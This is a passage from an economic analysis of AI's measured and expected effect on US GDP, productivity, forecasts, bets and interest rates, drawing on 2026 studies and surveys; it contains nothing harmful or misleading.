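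Even after subtracting imports, the sum doesn't show how much smaller the economy would be without the data centres, because builders and electricians would have worked on something else. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, tried to allow for this with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. In the simulation, the data centre boom has raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3 percent in total, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying rise in share prices. The economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates and discouraged other investment, especially in housing. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also found lower housing investment offsetting the data centres. Furman stresses that the estimate comes from one model, but it is closer than the sum to what most people mean when they ask how much AI has added.

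Higher prices also account for part of the spending. According to 金融界, consumer prices for a group of goods that includes computers and software rose by nearly 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3 percent a year for three years. Memory chips and storage became more expensive, and some software companies may have passed on the cost of new AI features.

Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. Morgan Stanley expects capital spending by cloud companies to rise from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027 and $1.77 trillion in 2028. Spending would therefore grow by more than $700 billion in 2027 but only $110 billion in 2028. On this forecast, data centres would add little to growth in 2028, even with spending at a record.

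### Nvidia's missing income

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (August 2026) argues that the accounts subtract too much for imports. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but foreign companies make them, and Nvidia usually sells them to server makers abroad. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. A US data centre owner then buys it, inside a server, for $50,000. Nvidia's value added is $30,000 of that price.

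| | Complete accounts | Actual US accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the US data centre owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| US exports | +$30,000 | 0 |
| US imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on US GDP | +$30,000 | 0 |

The import price includes Nvidia's $30,000, so the subtraction removes it. This would be correct if the accounts had earlier recorded the same $30,000 as an export, but no export category includes it:

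- Customs records cover only goods that cross the US border, and these chips are already abroad when Nvidia sells them.
- Exports of intellectual property require a payment for the design. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC pays Nvidia nothing, because Nvidia is the customer.
- A category for goods that US companies buy and resell abroad covers only goods in unchanged condition, and contractors package and test the chips in between.

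Most companies that manufacture abroad do not cause this problem. When Apple imports an iPhone and sells it to an American, the import figure contains only what Apple paid the manufacturer, so Apple's markup stays in GDP.

Epoch AI uses Nvidia's US operating income as a stand-in for the value missing from GDP. It concludes that measured GDP growth over the past year was about 0.3 percentage points too low, which is about $90 billion of output. If Nvidia's income kept growing exponentially, the gap would reach almost 2 percentage points a year by the end of 2028.

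The estimate for the past year is plausible, but the projection is very unlikely. A gap that large would require Nvidia's US income to rise by more than $500 billion in one year, over four times the roughly $120 billion it earned in 2025. Its customers could hardly pay for that if their capital spending rose by only $110 billion in 2028, as Morgan Stanley expects.

Epoch AI asked the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, to check the reasoning. The Bureau replied that customs documents do not record such purchases and sales, and that no other source has the information. The reply confirms the gap in the data but not its size. In 2014 the Bureau decided not to change its main accounts, partly because the data were hard to collect and partly because critics objected to counting goods made overseas as US manufacturing exports. International guidelines from 2025 recommend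 the change more clearly, but the Bureau took five years to adopt the previous set.

Taiwan does follow the guidelines. Its GDP includes what Nvidia pays TSMC but not Nvidia's own markup, so that income is missing from world output too. Taiwan earns export income from the chips that the United States subtracts as imports, which makes the AI boom much easier to see in Taiwanese GDP.

The US accounts include Nvidia's profits in gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes and in theory equals GDP. But gross domestic income was 0.9 percent lower than GDP in early 2026, so it must contain larger errors of its own.

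The same difference may explain a small part of why output per hour rose by 5.0 percent over the past year in corporations outside finance, compared with 2.4 percent in business as a whole. Statisticians calculate corporate output from incomes, so it should include Nvidia's profits. These corporations produce about half of GDP, so a gap of 0.3 points for the whole economy would be about 0.6 points for them. That leaves 2 points unexplained, though much of that may disappear when later profit data come in.

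Correcting the accounts would make AI more visible, but mainly as income for a chip designer. It would not show that the companies buying the chips had become more productive.

### Have AI users become more productive?

Carollo and colleagues accept that US productivity growth has picked up but think the causes mostly came before generative AI. The higher average in the official figures starts at the end of 2019, nearly three years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and businesses took longer to adopt the technology.

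AI use so far also looks too light to explain the change. More than 40 percent of workers use AI at work, but only about 10 percent use it every day. If those daily users each produced 10 percent more, overall output per hour would be 1 percent higher. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.25 percentage points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. So the data are compatible with a modest benefit from AI or none.

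The Census Bureau finds that about 20 percent of firms use AI, while the other surveys that Carollo and colleagues cite give 58 to 78 percent. The results depend on how the question is worded and how much weight large firms receive. Most firms that use AI do so in only a few areas, such as marketing or personnel. Relatively few use it in research and development, where it could contribute most to long-run growth.

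Separate Federal Reserve research, described in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), attributes much of the recent improvement to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. When demand is strong, a factory can run its machines for longer and keep its staff busier, so output per hour rises without better technology. This kind of gain disappears when demand weakens. AI could still account for part of the improvement, because some of the new equipment is for AI and the AI boom has added to demand.

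Others see the beginning of an AI effect. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision of the official data showed signs of productivity gains from AI. Furman also believes there is a small increase but calls the signs debatable.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing industries. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the overall economy. But the sector includes software companies, and Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's sales. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue and few employees raises the sector's average even if no other company becomes more productive.

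Soto and colleagues use broader groups. Productivity grows faster in industries with high exposure to AI (information, finance, and professional and business services) than in industries with less exposure, but the trends in all groups have been fairly steady. If AI use were already having a large effect, the gap in growth should have widened.

In a survey described in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), executives report productivity gains from AI and expect larger ones, but the measured gains are smaller than those they perceive. They say the benefits come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs. Better products take time to sell and are hard to measure, so poor statistics, as well as optimism, could explain the difference.

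Comparing countries could help separate the effects of AI from causes specific to the United States. Bloom and coauthors surveyed 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and about 70 percent of firms reported using AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. If AI use were driving productivity, similar gains should eventually appear in all four countries. A pickup in the United States alone would suggest other causes, such as its investment boom.

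### What AI companies themselves produce

AI developers' revenue can grow very quickly without adding much to GDP. Suppose an accounting firm earns $1 million a year and starts paying $10,000 for AI. If it serves the same customers at the same prices, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $10,000 and the accounting firm's falls by the same amount, because GDP counts only the value each business adds to what it buys. GDP rises only if the firm does more or better work, or if the AI company sells directly to households or foreign customers.

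Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in September 2025 that AI had added $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, of which GDP included only $45 billion, according to Business Insider's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*. Fortune (2025) attributes the gap to the rule that sales from one business to another count only once a final product is sold. But that rule prevents double counting, so not all of the missing $115 billion is output that GDP failed to capture. Even if it were, it would be less than 0.4 percent of annual GDP, spread over almost three years.

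Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey tried to measure the AI industry as if it were a separate country trading with the rest of the economy. They put its output at about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8 percent of US GDP, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026). They find that quality-adjusted output grew by roughly 2,600 percent a year, mostly because of better algorithms. They want statistical agencies to start publishing separate accounts for AI.

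### How much could GDP be missing?

Real GDP depends on how statisticians adjust for quality. If a $20 chatbot subscription is far better than it was last year, its real value has risen, but a price index that records only the $20 will not reflect the improvement.

Korinek and McKelvey's estimate gives an idea of the largest possible error. Growth of 2,600 percent means 27 times as much output. Economists can handle such large changes by multiplying an industry's share of GDP by the logarithm of its growth:

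0.008 × ln 27 ≈ 0.026

The result is 2.6 percentage points of growth a year, more than the whole economy's recent growth rate. This is probably far too high an estimate of missing GDP, because much of the industry's output goes into developing new models or into other companies' products. Making a model 27 times as efficient also doesn't make it 27 times as useful for a task such as checking a letter.

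GDP also leaves out free services and work that people do for themselves. About half of US adults, or 130 million people, use AI outside work. If each received free service worth $20 a month, the total would be about $31 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of GDP. If AI also saved each of them an hour a week of household paperwork, valued at $20 an hour, that would add another 0.4 percent. These gains would raise the level of output, so they would increase growth only while use was spreading.

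AI can reduce GDP while making people better off. If someone uses a free chatbot to prepare a tax return instead of paying an accountant $300, spending falls until they spend the money on something else. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* argues that this kind of hidden output could eventually make up most economic activity. It points out that statisticians began counting research and development as investment in 2013, which raised GDP figures for earlier decades. Similar changes could reveal more of AI's contribution.

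At present, though, mismeasurement could hide a moderate effect much more easily than an explosive one. Unmeasured chip income, free services and quality improvements could plausibly conceal several tenths of a percentage point of annual growth, perhaps a full point or more with a generous quality adjustment. If the economy were actually growing by 10 percent a year instead of 2.2 percent, statisticians would have to miss about $2.4 trillion of additional output every year, nearly ten times the AI industry's estimated output in 2025.

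### Where an acceleration would appear first

Soto and colleagues expect AI's effects to appear in a typical order: models improve and become cheaper, companies invest and adopt them, and productivity rises later. Investment is already booming, so more of it would be little evidence of whether AI is useful. Regular, intensive use by ordinary businesses would be a better early sign. The Census Bureau surveys firms about AI every two weeks but mainly asks whether they use it at all, so surveys of daily use are more informative.

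The next sign would be a widening productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI. It would be most convincing in finance or professional services, where AI developers' own growth would distort the figures less than in software.

Prices could help confirm whether AI is raising productivity. Spending on data centres raises prices for chips, electricity and equipment, while productivity gains from AI should lower prices for services such as bookkeeping and legal advice. Carollo and colleagues find the price increases but cannot yet observe any cost savings from AI in inflation data.

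Productivity for the whole economy would probably change last, and a larger change would be noticed sooner. Annual growth often differs from its average by a percentage point or more, so the 0.1-point change that the Congressional Budget Office expects could go unnoticed for decades. Growth of 5 percent, as in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario for 2030, would be noticeable within a year or two.

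## What do forecasters, bets and markets expect?

Economists expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030, but most expect the US economy to keep growing at about its recent pace. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that economists' median forecast is GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Some AI company leaders expect growth about five times as fast. Bond yields and investment plans give indirect evidence of what people with money at stake believe.

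### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

The Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026, with a grant from Open Philanthropy. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average to complete.

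Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners, and the group had fewer top publications than the economists invited. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, nevertheless describes them as "leading". Karger and colleagues found that adjusting the results for experience and region made little difference.

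Respondents estimated the chance of three scenarios for AI in 2030.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do in 2030 | Probability, average economist |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive taxis anywhere people can drive | 47.4% |
| Rapid | surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

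An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, but businesses might be slow to use it. All the answers date from before March 2026, so they don't reflect the rapid improvement in AI agents since then.

The next table gives each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth. The last column shows the range from the median pessimistic forecast (10th percentile) to the median optimistic one (90th percentile).

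| Group | Overall forecast, 2045–49 | Rapid AI progress, 2025–29 | Rapid AI progress, 2045–49 | Range, rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Growth forecasts for moderate AI progress fall between the overall forecast and the forecast for rapid progress. If forecasters are consistent, their overall forecast is the average of their forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. So if economists expect growth of about 2.7 percent with moderate progress in the late 2020s, they must expect roughly 2 percent with slow progress.

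Economists and AI experts disagree mainly about how capable AI would affect the economy. Both groups put the chance of at least moderate AI progress at just over 60 percent. But if progress is rapid, the economists' forecast for the late 2040s implies growth that would double the economy every 20 years, while the AI experts' forecast implies a doubling every 13 years.

The economists' forecast of 3.5 percent growth is low for a world in which AI surpasses people at most tasks. Even Moll and Imas, who argue against double-digit growth, consider 4 to 5 percent reasonable. The economists' most common reason for their forecast was that new technology takes decades to spread. They also expect more people to leave the labour force under rapid progress, leaving about 7 percent fewer workers in 2050 than under slow progress, but this lowers growth by only about 0.3 percentage points a year.

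Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that differences between scenarios for AI capability in 2030 account for only 5.2 percent of the variation in growth forecasts. Even if forecasters knew how capable AI would be, they would still disagree about growth almost as much. This contradicts the common view that growth forecasts differ mainly because people disagree about whether AGI is coming. The researchers capped growth at 10 percent when they combined the forecasts, although some experts predicted far more, so the survey is poor evidence about the chance of explosive growth.

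### Professional forecasters and AI company leaders

Professional forecasters expect slightly less growth than the surveyed economists. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 32 forecasters predicted growth of 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2029. According to Chinn's *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (2026), forecasters in the November edition still expected growth and gave a contraction a low probability.

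The gap is wider over the long run. For the late 2040s, Karger and colleagues compare the economists' forecast of 2.5 percent growth with two outside forecasts of 1.3 and 1.6 percent. An ageing population would normally slow growth, so a forecast of steady growth may include a boost of around 1 percentage point a year, much of it presumably from AI.

AI company leaders expect far faster growth. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years, which means growth of 12 to 15 percent a year, close to the prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) quotes Musk's forecast and estimates the value of what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If this means 300 million additional workers, each as productive as the average cognitive worker, it would add $52 trillion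 a year, more than the US economy produces.

These leaders profit if investors believe them. When Musk's company SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026, it estimated its potential AI market at $26.5 trillion, including $22.7 trillion for the entire digital economy. By September, lawyers were working on stock market listings for Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). But the leaders also see new models before anyone else, so their views on AI's abilities deserve some weight. Their early access is less useful for predicting how fast hospitals and builders will adopt the technology.

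### The bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, five people bet on whether US growth would become extremely fast by the end of 2033. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* pays the fast-growth side if real GDP per capita in any quarter is 15 percent or more above its previous peak, meaning the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore does not count. Only humans count as population.

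| Side | Bettors and stakes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | William MacAskill $10,000, Samuel Albanie $25,000, Tom Cohen $25,000 | $60,000 |
| No fast growth | Benjamin Moll $40,000, Andrew Ho $200,000 | $240,000 |

The fast-growth side risks $1 to win $4, so it breaks even on average if it has a 20% chance of winning. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* supports Moll's side but describes the disagreement as genuine.

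If the bettors care only about money, MacAskill thinks the chance of fast growth is higher than the 20 percent break-even probability, and the other side thinks it is lower. The bet doesn't reveal how far either estimate is from 20 percent, so MacAskill's could be 25 percent or 90 percent.

Money may also be worth less to people in a world of explosive growth. Suppose such growth made the bettors twice as rich, and an extra dollar mattered half as much to them. Winning four dollars would feel like winning two, so the fast-growth side would need a one-in-three chance of winning to break even. For the same reason, Moll's side could accept the bet even if it thought its chance of losing was as high as a third.

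Other factors also make the odds harder to interpret. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, and MacAskill might value that donation more in a world with very powerful AI. Nobody has set money aside, so payment depends on the losers' willingness, possibly after great upheaval. The bettors also chose to take part and may enjoy the publicity.

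The condition is also demanding. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, with growth just over 15 percent in 2030, would barely meet it. Moll's side would still win if output per person grew by 14 percent a year until the end of 2033, which would make Americans two and a half times as rich.

### What interest rates imply about growth

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI either to speed up growth or to cause human extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Expecting extinction also removes the reason to save for the future.

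The standard formula, called the Ramsey rule, is:

real interest rate = impatience + growth of consumption ÷ willingness to shift spending over time

Impatience is the return people would want for waiting a year even if their income stayed the same. Chow and colleagues set it at 1 percent and set the willingness to shift spending over time at 1. Per-person growth of 1 percent then gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Economists usually put this willingness between 0.2 and 2. Even at 2, growth of 30 percent would imply a real rate of 16 percent.

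Actual real rates are high by recent standards but far below that level. Yields on US inflation-protected government bonds, known as TIPS, measure them directly. The ten-year yield rose from 1.84 percent in November 2025 (Enna, 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843%*) to 2.44 percent in July 2026 (Tipswatch, 2026, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*). In August, the 30-year yield reached 2.97 percent, the highest at an auction in nearly 25 years (Tipswatch, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*).

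*AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that ordinary ten-year bonds yielded 5.10 percent in mid-October. Bond prices at the end of that month implied inflation of 2.36 percent a year, so the ten-year real rate was roughly 2.7 percent. Under Chow and colleagues' values, that rate corresponds to per-person growth of 1.7 percent, close to the historical trend.

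Investors as a group therefore do not seem confident that explosive growth will arrive within ten years. The test is much worse at detecting a small chance of it. Suppose consumption per person normally grows by 1.5 percent a year, but there is a 10 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent after seven years.

| Next ten years | Value today of $100 paid in ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
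| Ordinary growth, certain | $78 | 2.5% |
| Explosive growth after seven years, certain | $37 | about 10% |
| 10% chance of explosive growth | $74 | about 3.1% |

The 10 percent chance raises the real rate by only about 0.6 percentage points, as much as the ten-year rate rose between November 2025 and July 2026. An increase of that size can easily have other causes. Tipswatch attributes most of the 2026 rise to an inflation shock. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) points to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. If AI companies are pushing up rates by borrowing to build data centres, the higher rates reflect AI investment but not necessarily faster growth.

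Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits for the rise in long-term yields. Yields barely moved when AI stocks fell in early November, which would be surprising if AI had driven them up. But MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields did fall during October's sell-off, when investors rushed into safe government bonds. 金融界 reports that inflation-linked bonds around the world lost 1.91 percent over all of November, so real yields rose even as investors worried more about slow growth. Expectations of tighter central bank policy can produce this combination, so Chow and colleagues apply their test only to long-term rates.

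### Objections to the interest-rate test

Chow and colleagues support the formula with data from inflation-linked bonds. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But these periods overlap, so the data contain fewer independent cases than they seem to, and no case includes growth anywhere near 30 percent.

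Rates could also stay low even if investors expected AI to make the economy much richer. Chow and colleagues discuss several reasons:

- People save more when the future is uncertain, in case they turn out to be among the losers.
- New goods, such as treatments that extend life, could keep an extra dollar valuable even to the rich.
- If people care mainly about their income compared with others', growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less.

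Most people cannot buy shares in private AI companies, so an AI boom could make the economy richer while making many investors poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model, largely written by an AI system, in which investors buy listed AI stocks as insurance against that outcome. High prices for those stocks would then partly reflect investors' fear of becoming poorer.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tests how bond markets react to AI news, using 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Simple theory would predict higher yields if good news about AI raised expected growth.

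The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. They persisted when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three releases and when they controlled for economic news. So investors seem to react to AI progress, but the reason is unclear. In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty such declines would total about 1.5 points, most of ordinary growth per person, which is hard to believe.

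Yields could also fall without investors expecting slower growth. AI gains may go to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy safe bonds. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, so investors might accept a lower yield on it. Andrews and Farboodi cite a follow-up study by Björkegren, which finds that yields fall around releases of models that companies keep private but rise around releases of models that anyone can download, possibly because investors expect freely available models to spread the gains more widely. If effects like these can make yields fall even when investors expect faster growth, low real rates are weak evidence against a boom.

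### What AI companies' spending implies

Companies also reveal their expectations when they invest. Wachter and Wachter study Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, whose combined capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. They estimate that it will reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027, and ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even.

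They assume that AI equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year and that the 2022 spending just replaced what wore out. The companies' capital was then worth $620 billion (155 ÷ 0.25). Between 2024 and 2027 they spend $2,452 billion in total, which the model divides as follows:

- $1,047 billion to expand the capital stock from $620 billion to $1,667 billion
- $155 billion to replace wear in the first year
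- $1,250 billion to replace wear in the next three years

The stock of AI capital grows 2.7-fold. In the model, the best amount of capital is proportional to productivity, so companies that spend this much must believe that AI's productivity has also risen 2.7-fold. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of conference call on AI investment*, Jessica Wachter stresses that this increase applies to AI capital, not the whole economy. The AI sector starts at only about 3 percent of output, so GDP is about 5 percent higher by 2030.

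Wachter and Wachter's larger forecasts depend on further booms of the same size. They assume a 50 percent chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The 50 percent chance represents maximum uncertainty and does not come from the spending data. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* therefore treats the moderate scenario as the most useful and the other two as unlikely extremes, although their combined probability in the model is 75 percent.

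Even the moderate result depends on companies being right about their investments. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, like the spending on fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Companies may also overspend because each hopes to win the same customers. Calculated separately for each company, the implied productivity gain ranges from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle.

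The estimated GDP gain also depends on the assumption that one third of the AI sector's output goes to the owners of capital. The sector must then produce three dollars of value for every dollar that data centres earn for their owners. AI companies have few employees for their revenue, so capital's share could well be larger. If it were two thirds, the same spending would imply a GDP gain of about 2.6 percent instead of 5.

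Wachter and Wachter assume that each year after 2030 has a 4 percent chance of another boom, a figure they infer from stock prices. This brings expected growth to about 7 percent a year in the very long run, once AI dominates the economy. Yet safe real interest rates rise by only about half a percentage point, because people save more when they don't know whether the booms will come. In this model, today's real rates would be compatible with much faster growth than the Ramsey rule suggests.
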